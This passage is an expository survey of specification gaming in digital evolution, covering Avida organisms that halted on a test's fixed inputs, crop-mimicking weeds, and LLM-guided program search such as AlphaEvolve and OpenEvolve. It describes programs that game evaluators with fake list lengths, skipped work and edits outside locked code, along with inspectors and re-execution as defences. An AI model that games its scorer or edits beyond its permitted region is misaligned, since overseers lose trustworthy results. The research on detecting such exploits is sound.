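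In a second experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and not a white square, under lamps that flashed at different rates. The controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real-world trials. Earlier controllers, evolved on the real robot, were about 80% reliable under constrained lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

These results are impressive, but each comes from one evolved controller tested many times, and no comparison run kept the irrelevant features fixed. The camera experiment also used a different kind of neural network from the earlier work, because the original kind never became reliable in the randomised simulator. The new network may therefore account for some of the improvement over the earlier controllers.

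With this method, no reliable controller evolves if the designer varies too much. The variation also removes real regularities that a controller could have used, so a solution like Thompson's circuit could not evolve.

According to Jakobi, the hardest part is identifying which features to vary. Cheney's team could have made the vibrating robots score unreliably by drawing the time step at random for each trial, but the team would first have had to suspect the time step. Noise also cannot remove a fault that is present in every trial. The Q*bert program contained its scoring bug however a game began, so varying the start could at most have made the bug harder to reach.

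Another approach is to estimate where the simulator can be trusted. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) adds a function that scores how well each solution should transfer to the real device, so that the search accounts for the simulator's limits.

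## Digital organisms that behaved differently when tested

A gap like the one between simulation and reality can also arise inside a computer if a program tests candidates in one environment and lets them reproduce in another. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, encountered this when he tried to stop digital organisms from getting faster. Jeff Clune told Software Engineering Daily (2018) that this story led to the collection of anecdotes he organised with Lehman and Dusan Misevic.

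### A test with fixed inputs

Ofria wanted to know how organisms evolve to cope with a high mutation rate. An Avida organism can gain by performing rewarded calculations, which earn it processor time, or by having a genome that still works after mutation. According to an article from Caltech, these can conflict, because at high mutation rates a slow replicator can beat a fast one if mutations harm it less. To study robustness to mutation separately, Ofria tried to keep speed from improving.

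According to Lehman and colleagues, he set up the system to work as follows:

1. It paused whenever a mutation occurred.
2. It put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. It deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population.

Harmful and neutral mutations could still get through, but replication should never have sped up. Replication rates did not rise at first, but later they began to.

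Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the main population received random ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. Their measured replication rate was therefore zero, no faster than any parent's, so the system kept them. In the main population, they received other numbers, performed the rewarded tasks and replicated faster than their parents had.

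A mutant that failed to replicate would not have looked suspicious. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* explains that most Avida mutations that affect fitness either slow replication or destroy it. Ofria was also studying how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he had a reason to leave them alone.

Lehman and colleagues don't list the mutations, but two would have been enough. First, a mutation makes a program halt when it receives the test's numbers. Those numbers rarely come up in the population, so the mutation does almost no harm there and can persist by chance. Later, a second mutation lets the program perform a rewarded task. Because the program halts during the test, the improvement goes undetected. Without the first mutation, the system would have deleted the second one immediately.

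In an earlier account, Ofria told Discover (2005) that the organisms stopped processing numbers when tested, not that they stopped replicating. Either behaviour would pass the test, because an organism that skips the rewarded tasks replicates no faster than a parent that never did them. Ofria could have caught organisms that stopped replicating by also deleting every mutant that failed to replicate in the test, but this would not have caught organisms that only skipped the tasks. The extra deletions would have had little other effect, since a program that really can't copy itself leaves no descendants anyway.

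### Random inputs

Ofria then drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs the population received, so that no particular set of numbers marked the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. For example, a program could perform a task only when the first number it read was even.

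A simplified calculation shows why this works. Assume that:

- the parent never performs the task and replicates at a rate of 1;
- performing the task doubles the rate;
- the mutant performs it in a random half of all periods of equal length;
- the test covers one such period, and the system deletes the mutant if it measures a rate above 1;
- the system doesn't test the mutant or its exact copies again.

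The mutant has a 50% chance of not performing the task during the test, in which case it survives. Its average replication rate afterwards is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, which is 50% faster than the parent. A mutant that always performs the task would replicate at a rate of 2, but the test always detects it and the system deletes it.

The test puts the task at only a temporary disadvantage, because the mutant takes the test once and keeps its higher rate. If it leaves 1.5 offspring per round for every one that the parent's type leaves, its expected numbers relative to that type are 0.5 × 1.5^t after t rounds. This ratio is 0.75 after one round, 1.125 after two, and about 29 after ten.

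The last assumption favors the mutant too much, because in Ofria's set-up every new mutation triggered another test. Suppose half of all offspring carry a new mutation that has no relevant effect, and the system still compares each of these offspring with the original rate of 1. A type that performs the task with probability q then loses a fraction q/2 of its offspring to the test, so each round it multiplies by (1 + q)(1 − q/2) relative to the original type.

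| Chance of performing the task | Chance of passing one test | Average rate afterwards | Growth per round, with retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 | 1.045 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.9 | 1.045 |
| 1 | 0% | – | – |

With these figures, the best compromise is to perform the task exactly half the time. A lower mutation rate would favour performing it more often, since fewer offspring would be tested.

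Running more tests on each mutant reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A mutant that performs the task half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected in ten independent tests, but one that performs it a tenth of the time has a 35% chance and still replicates 10% faster than its parent. Stricter testing would therefore favour smaller improvements, which can add up.

### The repair that held

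In 2005, Ofria told Discover that he could control anything in Avida, except that he couldn't stop the organisms from adapting. Lehman and colleagues report that he eventually found a way, by tracking replication rates along each lineage and having the system delete, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

This worked because the system now measured replication in the population itself instead of in a separate test. An organism that performed a task half the time could pass a single test by chance, but it could not benefit from the task without replicating faster in the population. It could avoid deletion only by not replicating faster, which is what Ofria had wanted.

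The fix requires a record of every organism's ancestors and how quickly they replicated. Avida can keep such a record, but few people who breed living things can.

### Deletion is also selection

Ofria added the test to block selection for fast replication, but deleting the organisms that fail it selects for any organism that passes. Organisms that always replicate slowly pass, and so do those that slow down only during the test. The latter have an advantage because they replicate faster afterwards.

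Any difference between the test and the rest of an organism's life can serve as a cue, provided that mutation can produce a genome that responds to it and responding increases fitness overall. In Ofria's first version, the cue was the test's fixed inputs. If he had removed the fixed inputs but always run the test for the same short time, organisms that began performing tasks only later in life might have evolved instead.

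Removing every cue is not enough if the test is too short. In the second version, the organisms didn't need to distinguish the test from ordinary life, because their behaviour varied and a single sample of it often gave the wrong result. Randomising had been enough for the networks that alternated between eating and refusing, but it was not enough here.

### Weeds that look like crops

Rice farmers have long tested plants by appearance. They pull up the ones that don't look like rice, and the weeds they miss produce seed. In the 1930s, the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeds can come to resemble crops in this way, and biologists now call this resemblance *Vavilovian mimicry*.

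The test need not involve a person's eyesight. Vetch, a weed of lentil fields, normally has round seeds, but one form has flat seeds like a lentil's. Farmers could not separate these flat seeds from the lentils when they cleaned the harvest, so they sowed both the following year.

The best genetic evidence comes from barnyard grass, a common weed of rice paddies. In *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the biologist Kenneth Olsen explains that hand weeding over hundreds of generations favoured strains that closely mimic rice. Most barnyard grass sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but the mimics grow upright and have green stems.

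Olsen worked on the study with Longjiang Fan's group at Zhejiang University. In 2017 the group grew more than 800 samples of the weed in an experimental paddy, with three replicates of each, and the next year it repeated the trial with about 250 of them (*Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*). The researchers then compared the genomes of 328 samples from the Yangtze River basin, which they divided into mimics, non-mimics and a mixed group (Zhejiang University, *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry*, 2019).

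The mimics split from the non-mimics an estimated 1,000 years ago. They were less genetically diverse, which suggests that they descend from a small population. Parts of their genome showed signs of selection and contained 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape. One of these genes, LAZY1, helps control the angle at which the shoots grow.

The date falls in the Song dynasty, when the population was growing quickly and rice was replacing wheat as the staple grain. Farmers may have weeded their paddies more thoroughly as a result.

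This is good evidence that selection shaped the upright form, but weaker evidence that weeding was the cause. A few plants that happened to colonise the paddies could also have founded a population with low diversity, and upright growth might help a weed compete for light among rice plants even if nobody pulled up the others. Weeding would better explain why the resemblance is especially close in seedlings, when hand weeding is most likely to remove the plant, and why the stems are green, which has no obvious advantage in competing for light. Olsen also notes that the mimic never became widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States, and speculates that this is because farmers there rely on machines, though American paddies differ from Chinese ones in other ways too. A direct test would be to weed some paddies by hand and others by machine for many generations.

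Many farmers now use herbicides instead, which changes the test again. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, found several mutations that make barnyard grasses resistant by altering the molecules that herbicides target. Looking like rice does not protect a plant from herbicide, so the mimics may gradually lose their resemblance. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* lists this as an open question, along with whether the resemblance puts the plants at a disadvantage.

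A weed that passes the farmer's test can also be useful to the farmer. Rye began as a weed in wheat and barley fields. Weeding favoured rye that looked like the crop, and harvesting favoured plants that kept their seeds until the farmer collected them. Farmers had not meant to select for that second trait, but they wanted it in a grain. On poor soils with cold winters, rye outgrew the wheat and became the crop.

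Among both the weeds and Ofria's organisms, removal favoured those that avoided it. But a mimic weed's stems are green whether or not anyone is weeding, whereas Ofria's first organisms behaved differently when given the test's numbers.

### Was it deception?

People usually tell Ofria's story as one of deceit. In Discover, Ofria has the organisms say "Let's play dead", and Clune has them reason that they will die if they do well on the test. Whether this is literally deceit depends on what deception requires.

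A functional definition requires no mind. On this view, an organism deceives a receiver when four conditions hold:

1. The receiver responds to some feature of the organism.
2. The response would be appropriate if something were true that is actually false.
3. The organism benefits from the response.
4. The feature spread because of that benefit.

The barnyard grass meets all four conditions of the definition if hand weeding is what favoured it. The farmer sees an upright green seedling and leaves it alone, which would be right if it were rice. The plant survives, and its ancestors became common because farmers had spared them too. A herbicide-resistant weed does not meet the definition, because it survives without anything responding to it as if it were a crop.

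Ofria's first organisms also meet the functional definition of deception. The system measured a rate of zero and kept the mutant, which would have been correct if the mutant were no faster than its parent. Halting on the test numbers became common because it prevented deletion. The definition requires only that the receiver respond, so it applies even if a few lines of testing code can't be deceived in the usual sense, and the false result misled Ofria as well.

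The organisms in the second round are harder to classify. The trait of performing a task half the time spread partly because it got organisms through the test, so the fourth condition holds. But the test accurately measured what the organism did in that period, and the organism did nothing special during the test. The mistake was treating one period as typical, which looks more like a sampling error than a false signal, although a very broad reading of the second condition would include it.

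A stricter definition of deception requires the deceiver to try to make someone else believe something the deceiver believes is false. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Ofria's organisms did this. A program can halt when given particular numbers without representing the test, the deletion that follows, or Ofria. This behaviour does not require goals, whether or not evolved systems can have them.

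The two definitions also lead to different expectations when the test changes. An agent that intended to hide its speed would have a reason to look for another way to do so. An organism that halts on certain numbers will replicate at full speed when the test supplies different numbers, and the system will delete it. Mutation then has to produce a new type that can pass, such as one that performs its tasks only half the time.

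## Program evolution with a language model writing the mutations

Ofria's organisms could get past a new test only after random copying errors produced the right program. Some recent systems replace those errors with a *large language model*, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code that can rewrite software on request. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. The user describes the goal to the language model, so its edits can depend on what the software is for, unlike the mutations in GenProg, which also evolved software.

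### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluator that scores any program. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from a store of earlier programs, favouring high scores.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent, the description and any advice from the user.
3. A language model replies with an edit to the parent's code.
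4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. If the new program works and ranks high enough, it goes into the store.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways of keeping the store varied. One is to divide it into islands, which are separate populations that evolve side by side. The other is MAP-Elites, the algorithm from the robot experiments, which keeps the best candidate of each kind.

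Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. A typical problem is to find the best object by some measure, such as a network with as many links as possible but no triangles. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

A call to a language model takes far more computation than a random mutation, so the researchers usually evolved programs that search for the object instead of evolving the object directly. Each program had a fixed time to search, say 100 seconds, and its score was that of the best object it found. One call to the model could therefore produce a program that tried millions of objects by ordinary, fast methods.

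### What the model adds

Informed mutation needs fewer attempts. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from a language model, whereas Georgiev and colleagues report that thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. The model can also bring in ideas from other fields. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied three similar systems to problems in computer engineering. One problem was to spread the parts of a large AI model across many processors, which includes deciding how many copies of each part to keep. One evolved program chose the number of copies with Hamilton's method, which is used in political science to allocate seats in a legislature. Random changes to the code would be very unlikely to produce this solution.

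But an informed mutation is still usually a small change to the parent. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, started several runs from a scoring formula that used five measurements. The code listed 17 measurements that a program could use, including three that together gave much better results. In four runs totalling 2,000 iterations, no program used any of those three. The model was fairly small, and a stronger one might have done better.

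The description of the goal affects only which variants the model proposes. Selection depends on the evaluator's scores, so a program that serves the goal gets more offspring only if it scores higher. If an exploit scores higher than a program that serves the goal, the exploit will spread as it would under blind mutation, so the rule "you get what you select for" still applies.

Informed mutation could make exploits rarer or more common. A model that has the task description may propose intended solutions more often, and those that appear before any exploit have more time to spread. The same model can also write exploits too complicated for random mutations to produce. Measuring the net effect would require running the same search with and without the description.

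A description also doesn't remove the need for a score that rewards partial progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mathematician whose search had stalled while trying to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in any number of dimensions) as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions did not distinguish better partial solutions from worse ones. Giving credit for cutting most of the edges would help, but the mathematician pointed out that cutting 99% is a very different problem from cutting 100%. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge. This penalty is a proxy, and someone has to choose its size.

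### A list with a false length

That exchange comes from a three-month study of 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve in more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers from the results. Bäuerle and colleagues describe exploits as a frequent failure but don't count them. One participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating".

Another participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. If a problem asks for as many points as possible, the evaluator might count them by checking the length of the list that a program returns. In Python, the language of these experiments, a program can define its own type of list and set the length it reports, so a list of ten points could report a length of a million. This would work even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator. An evaluator could prevent this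 trick by copying the points into an ordinary list and counting them itself.

### A compression program that compressed nothing

Poudel and colleagues found much simpler exploits. While a language model works through a long prompt, it stores some numbers for every word or piece of a word. This store, the *KV cache*, can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers look for rules that throw away the least useful entries. The researchers evolved such rules with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. They scored each rule by how well a language model answered test questions after the rule had shrunk the cache.

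In two of four runs, the best rule scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. With the whole cache, the model scored 95.7. The researchers found this suspiciously close, checked which entries the rules had kept, and found that both rules had kept all of them. The original code moved the most useful entries to the end and returned only those. A mutation had deleted the step that removed the rest, so the program returned everything. The evaluator never compared the number of entries returned with the number allowed.

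When the researchers restored the cut, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best rule from their main project scored 84.6.

The deletion was five characters long. A random error or a programmer's mistake could have produced it, so the exploit is no evidence that the model was trying to get around the test. Selection would have favoured the program whether or not the model intended this.

A longer run later lost a good solution in the same way. At iteration 1,073, its best program was a genuine rule that scored 90.7 on the main test, at a slightly milder level of compression. By iteration 1,264, a program without the cut had scored 95.6 and taken its place. The search did not keep the genuine rule, and the researchers had to go back to the earlier result.

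### Three scorers out of five

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how many tokens these searches use. They examined 600 runs of 200 iterations each, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. They also checked whether the winning programs actually performed the tasks. On three of the five tasks, the scorer accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

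| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 300 database transactions | A schedule with 3 of them | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds cheaply | A plan that delivered nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds cheaply | A plan with a false price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving requests to language models | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
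| Packing circles in a square | – | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | – | 0 of 120 |

The last two tasks are geometry problems whose evaluators check the output. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

The schedule with three transactions scored about 21,000, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. The tournament calculation predicts this takeover for any type that outscores its rivals.

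Three of the 120 scheduling runs ended this way. If each exploit took over soon after it first appeared, exploits appeared three times in 24,000 proposals, or once in 8,000. A researcher who tested the scorer with one run would have had a 2.5% chance of seeing the exploit. Someone who made 40 runs and kept the best program would have had about a 64% chance of keeping one that used it (1 − 0.975^40).

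The exploit also distorted the researchers' comparison between evolution and asking the model for thousands of independent programs and keeping the best. On the scheduling task, one evolutionary method appeared to beat the best independent program by a factor of 5.06, but without the exploits the factor was 1.02. When both approaches could use the same amount of computing, measured by the text that the model processed, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where it won by 23 to 28%. With a different language model, evolution's advantage was larger, averaging 30% on the three engineering tasks.

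The other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced no scheduling exploits among the 118 winners that the researchers checked. It may be less prone to them, but if its true rate were also 2.5%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none.

Cheng and colleagues, whose group assembled the three engineering tasks, had argued that such problems suit automated search because solutions are easy to verify, for example by checking that a load balancer schedules every task. They also warned that evolved solutions are only as strong as their evaluators. The scorer here didn't count the transactions in a schedule, although that check is easy.

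### Limiting what the model can edit

In the long KV-cache run, the code that cut the list was supposed to be off limits. Comments in the file marked the start and end of the editable part, and this code was outside it. But OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers. When the model proposed an edit, the software replaced the matching text wherever it appeared in the file. Poudel and colleagues say in one place that the prompt never mentioned the markers, and in another that it told the model to edit only the marked part, so it isn't clear whether the model ignored an instruction or never received one.

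They propose rejecting any edit outside the markers, which would take about ten lines of code. This would have stopped the long run's exploit but not the earlier ones, because in those runs the model was allowed to edit the code that chose the entries. A check that the program returns the right number of entries would have stopped all of these exploits.

Locking the evaluator doesn't protect it from a misleading output either, as the false list length shows. It is still worth limiting what the model can edit, because a model that can rewrite the evaluator can raise scores without any other exploit.

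### Looking for loopholes before the run

The AlphaEvolve team gave the mathematicians a *critique agent*, a language model that examines the description, starting program and evaluator before a run. Its prompt lists exploits the team had already seen. Bäuerle and colleagues say it was good at spotting common ones, but new exploits still appeared regularly once evolution began. They didn't compare experiments with and without the agent, and they describe the evidence for their tools as limited.

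A list of past exploits will miss new ones. The mathematicians dealt with this by doing short trial runs, looking at pictures of the results, closing any loophole that had appeared and starting again. This works when an exploit turns up early, but it would usually have missed the one in the scheduling task, because that exploit appeared in so few runs.

Weimer's advice to try an empty program on every test is also useful here. A KV-cache rule that does nothing keeps the whole cache, so running one through the evaluator before evolution started would have shown that it gets a near-perfect score. An almost empty schedule might have exposed the scheduling fault too.

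### A second model to inspect the winners

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that adds an inspection step to the loop. Its mutations are written by *coding agents*, language models that can open files, run programs and correct their own errors over many steps. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second model checks whether its code solves the problem or exploits the scoring. A candidate that fails inspection can't become a parent.

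The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a unit square, with the sum of the radii as the score. When the stronger of two models wrote the code, the inspector rejected 7.8% of candidates in one set-up and 16.6% in another. It rejected none when the weaker model wrote the code. They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits.

The inspector was the weaker model, so in half of these experiments it was inspecting code written by the same model and could have missed exploits. The runs without an inspector are a partial check on this. In those runs, the stronger model's top scores exceeded ten billion, while the weaker model's best was a believable 2.636. The difference between the two models therefore seems real for blatant exploits, though the evidence comes from one task and two runs per set-up.

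It is less clear that the inspector helped. For comparison, the researchers took the runs without one and discarded every score above 3. Such scores are impossible. If the radii are r₁ to r₂₆, the circles' total area can't exceed the square's, so

π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. The sum of the radii is therefore at most √(26/π), or about 2.88.

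With this simple cut-off, the stronger model reached 2.63599 in both set-ups. With the inspector, it reached 2.63599 in one and 2.63110 in the other. Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but by these figures it matched the cut-off in one set-up and did slightly worse in the other. Inspection also uses computing time that could have gone into more candidates.

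They did not measure how often the inspector was wrong. The 16.6% is too high if it rejected legitimate programs and too low if it missed subtle exploits. A score cut-off can also miss exploits, since a false score of 2.7 would pass. An evaluator that checks every circle's position and radius would catch that false score too. Oved and colleagues used such an evaluator for circle packing and found no exploits among 120 winners, although their model, unlike Vesper's agents, could not open files or run code.

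An inspector may be more useful where nobody can write a complete check, such as when code must be readable as well as fast. The inspector's mistakes then become part of the effective selection criterion, so programs it wrongly approves will spread.

### Running the winners again

Re-execution means running a finished program again and checking its output against the task. Oved and colleagues did this for the scheduling and cloud tasks. They went through each search's programs in order and re-ran a program only if it would have beaten the best valid one so far. This took about six re-runs per search instead of 200, and it exposed the three-transaction schedules.

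In the cloud task, a program submits a plan along with data about the network's links. The simulator calculated the plan's cost from that data instead of from the network it had supplied, so a plan could deliver everything and still be assigned a fraction of its true cost. Running the program again gave the same false cost, and the researchers found the fault only by comparing the submitted links with the real ones. One of the programs with a false cost had been the top result for its method.

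Seven of the winning cloud programs could not be run again. Re-running programs after a search is also too late to save the search. In three scheduling runs, the exploit had filled the top of the store so completely that the researchers had to drop the runs. They recommend recording how much of the task each program completes during the run. The system could then exclude programs that complete too little from breeding.

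### Evolving the model itself

Evolution can also change a language model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers usually adjust them with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy instead and reported that it was less prone to reward hacking.

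Their method starts from one set of weights, θ. In each round it makes N slightly altered copies by adding random noise, with N as small as 30. The noise for copy n is σεₙ, where εₙ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and σ sets their size. Each copy answers the same questions and earns a reward. The program converts the rewards to standardised scores Zₙ, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then updates the weights:

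θ_new = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

The weights move towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly, and α sets the size of the step. No copy survives into the next round.

As a training method, this beat two standard forms of reinforcement learning with all seven language models tested on a puzzle that involves reaching a target number by arithmetic. One model with three billion weights went from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning result. These figures don't show how the method handles a faulty reward.

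Qiu and colleagues trained models to give concise answers. They say that reinforcement learning tends to hack the reward "if no other penalty is added", whereas the evolution strategy kept the models' behaviour reasonable. They argue this is because reinforcement learning improves a single solution, while the evolution strategy improves the average of many nearby solutions, which is harder to exploit.

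The explanation makes sense for fragile exploits, for the same reason that Jakobi's varied trials favoured robust controllers. If weights that solve the task as intended always score 7, and an exploit scores 10 but drops to 0 when noise breaks it, the exploit has the higher average score only if more than 70% of its altered copies still work.

Many exploits are robust. For example, if a reward depends only on brevity, a model that outputs almost nothing will score very well, and small changes to its weights may not make its outputs longer. Averaging would then offer little protection.

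Standardising the scores also limits the influence of a single extreme reward. With 30 copies, no standardised score can exceed √29, or about 5.4, even if the raw reward is ten billion. In a program store, by contrast, a program with that reward ranks first and can become a parent many times. Standardising slows an exploit down but doesn't stop it, because a high score in one round still moves the weights towards the exploit.

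The claim also concerns reinforcement learning without the penalty that developers often add to discourage the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. That penalty may prevent some of the same exploits. A stronger test would compare the two methods, each with and without the penalty, on rewards with known loopholes, including some that still work when noise is added to the weights and some that don't.

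## How selection favours robustness and replication over performance

The evolution strategy of Qiu and colleagues scores a set of weights by how well its altered copies perform. Ordinary digital evolution does something similar without being programmed to. Controller C beat controller B, for example, because mutation ruined fewer of C's offspring. A mediocre candidate can therefore displace an excellent one even when the fitness function and the simulator are sound.

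The Price equation counts such damage as imperfect transmission. For a forecast, a simple growth formula is more useful. Let w be a type's replication rate, U the average number of mutations per copy, and v the share of mutations that do no harm. A copy then has U(1 − v) harmful mutations on average. If mutations occur independently, the chance that a copy has none is e^(−U(1 − v)). If a single harmful mutation also prevents a copy from leaving descendants, then

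growth = w × e^(−U(1 − v))

Suppose a fast type has w = 1.0 and v = 0.2, while a slow type has w = 0.6 and v = 0.8.

| Mutations per copy (U) | Growth of fast type | Growth of slow type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If the population stays the same size, only the ratio of the two figures matters. They are equal when e^(0.6U) = 1/0.6, at a U of about 0.85. For a genome of 100 instructions, that is one error in every 118 instructions copied. At two mutations per copy, the ratio of slow to fast types almost doubles each generation. If they start in equal numbers, the slow type outnumbers the fast one by nearly 1,000 to 1 after ten generations. A fitness function that measured w would rank the fast type first throughout.

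### Survival of the flattest

Biologists often picture genotypes as points on a landscape, with similar genotypes close together and height showing how fast each one replicates. In Caltech's explanation of the research, the fast type sits on a high, narrow peak, and most mutations make its offspring replicate much more slowly. The slow type sits on a lower but flatter hill.

Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested whether genotypes that are robust to mutation can outcompete ones that replicate faster. They evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors, in identical environments but with one population at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population replicated at least 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

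The researchers then made the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower genotype began to win once the rate was high enough. Under the formula, a 1.5-fold advantage in speed disappears when U times the difference in v reaches ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the slower genotype's share of harmless mutations is 0.2 higher, that happens at about two mutations per copy.

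The outcome switched in all 12 pairs with a large difference in speed, which is strong evidence that robustness can outweigh speed. This doesn't show how often evolution produces slow, robust organisms, since the other 28 pairs had no such difference.

The result had a basis in *quasispecies theory*, which holds that at high mutation rates, selection favours the cloud of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate, which may not contain the fastest individual. Wilke and Adami (2003) point out that a population can therefore raise its average fitness while its individual replication rates fall. In the table above, when the slow type takes over a population at two mutations per copy, the average doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, counting ruined copies as zero, but the best organisms replicate at 0.6 instead of 1.0.

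An engineer may welcome some of this robustness, because a controller that still works after small random changes to its parameters may also tolerate slightly inaccurate motors. But if she wants the highest score, she should lower the mutation rate late in the run, or at least save the best candidate separately.

### Bloat

Genetic programmers encountered a kind of robustness that required more computation. Their evolved programs grew larger over the generations, until running them for the fitness test made the search extremely slow. The researchers could delete much of the code without changing what the programs did.

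Lee Altenberg proposed an explanation in 1994 for why evolved programs accumulate inert code. Mutating a program, or replacing part of it with part of another, usually makes it worse. If a program contains a lot of inert code, a random change is more likely to land there and do nothing. Inert code doesn't improve the program's own score, but it means that more of the program's offspring escape damage.

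Suppose every program has 20 working parts and the same score. Half of all offspring are exact copies, and the other half have one part replaced at random. Replacing a working part ruins the program.

| Inert parts | Changes that hit a working part | Intact offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 50% | 75% |
| 180 | 10% | 95% |

Programs with 20 inert parts have 75% of their offspring intact, compared with 60% for programs with five, so the ratio of the first group to the second grows by a factor of 75/60 = 1.25 each generation. If the groups start equal in number, the ratio is about 9 to 1 after ten generations. Later gains are smaller because no program can have more than 100% of its offspring intact.

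Bloat also slows improvement, which Lehman and colleagues consider more serious than the wasted computing time. A change can improve a program only if it affects what the program does, so in the example, a program with 180 inert parts needs eight times as many altered offspring as one with five inert parts to try the same number of changes to its working parts. Lehman and colleagues say evolution here has an "agenda" distinct from the programmer's.

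They present Altenberg's account as the solution to the mystery, and Altenberg is one of them. Other researchers have proposed explanations that don't need inert code to protect anything:

- William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in 1998 that there are far more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour. Once the score stops improving, random changes that preserve it will mostly lead to longer programs.
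- Terence Soule and James Foster pointed to *removal bias*. A change to an inert branch can remove only a small piece without cutting into working code, but the piece that replaces it can be any size. Offspring that survive the change therefore tend to be larger than their parents.
- Stephen Dignum and Poli blamed the way crossover distributes sizes. Swapping branches between programs leaves the average size unchanged but produces many tiny programs. These usually score badly, so selection removes them and the average rises.

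More than one of these causes may act in the same run. An experimenter could test Altenberg's explanation by giving every part the same chance of changing, say 1 in 100, instead of making one change per child. A longer program would then have more changes on average, but its 20 working parts would all stay intact with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, however much inert code surrounded them. If programs still grew under these conditions, something else would have to be causing the growth.

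Most programmers limit the size of programs or subtract a length penalty from the score. Too large a penalty favours tiny programs that do almost nothing.

### When robustness keeps genomes short

Selection for robustness can also have the opposite effect on length. Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon developed Aevol, the system with the secreted public good, to study gene order, but their results on it did not hold up statistically. Knibbe told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that the only clear signal was a trivial one, that genome size depended on the mutation rate in both the coding and non-coding parts. Duret replied that the result for the non-coding part was new.

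Aevol had reproduced *Drake's rule*, the observation that microbes with higher mutation rates have smaller genomes. Existing theory could explain why the coding part would shrink, since a genome with too many essential positions can't be copied reliably when errors are frequent. It didn't predict that the non-coding part would shrink too.

Aevol's copying errors include deletions and duplications of long stretches of the genome as well as changes to single letters. A longer genome has more places where a deletion or duplication can start, and the error may affect working genes far from that point. Inert code therefore exposes offspring to more damage in Aevol, whereas it protects them in Altenberg's account. According to Lehman and colleagues, a later mathematical model showed that this indirect selection for robustness strongly limits genome size.

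Avida genomes once doubled in length largely because of how the organisms copied them. Reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction noticed that its populations fell into two groups, one with genomes of about 50 instructions, like the ancestor's, and the other with about twice as many. An Avida organism copies its genome in a loop that checks after each pass whether it has copied the last instruction. In the doubled organisms' ancestors, a mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop, so the loop copied two instructions before each check.

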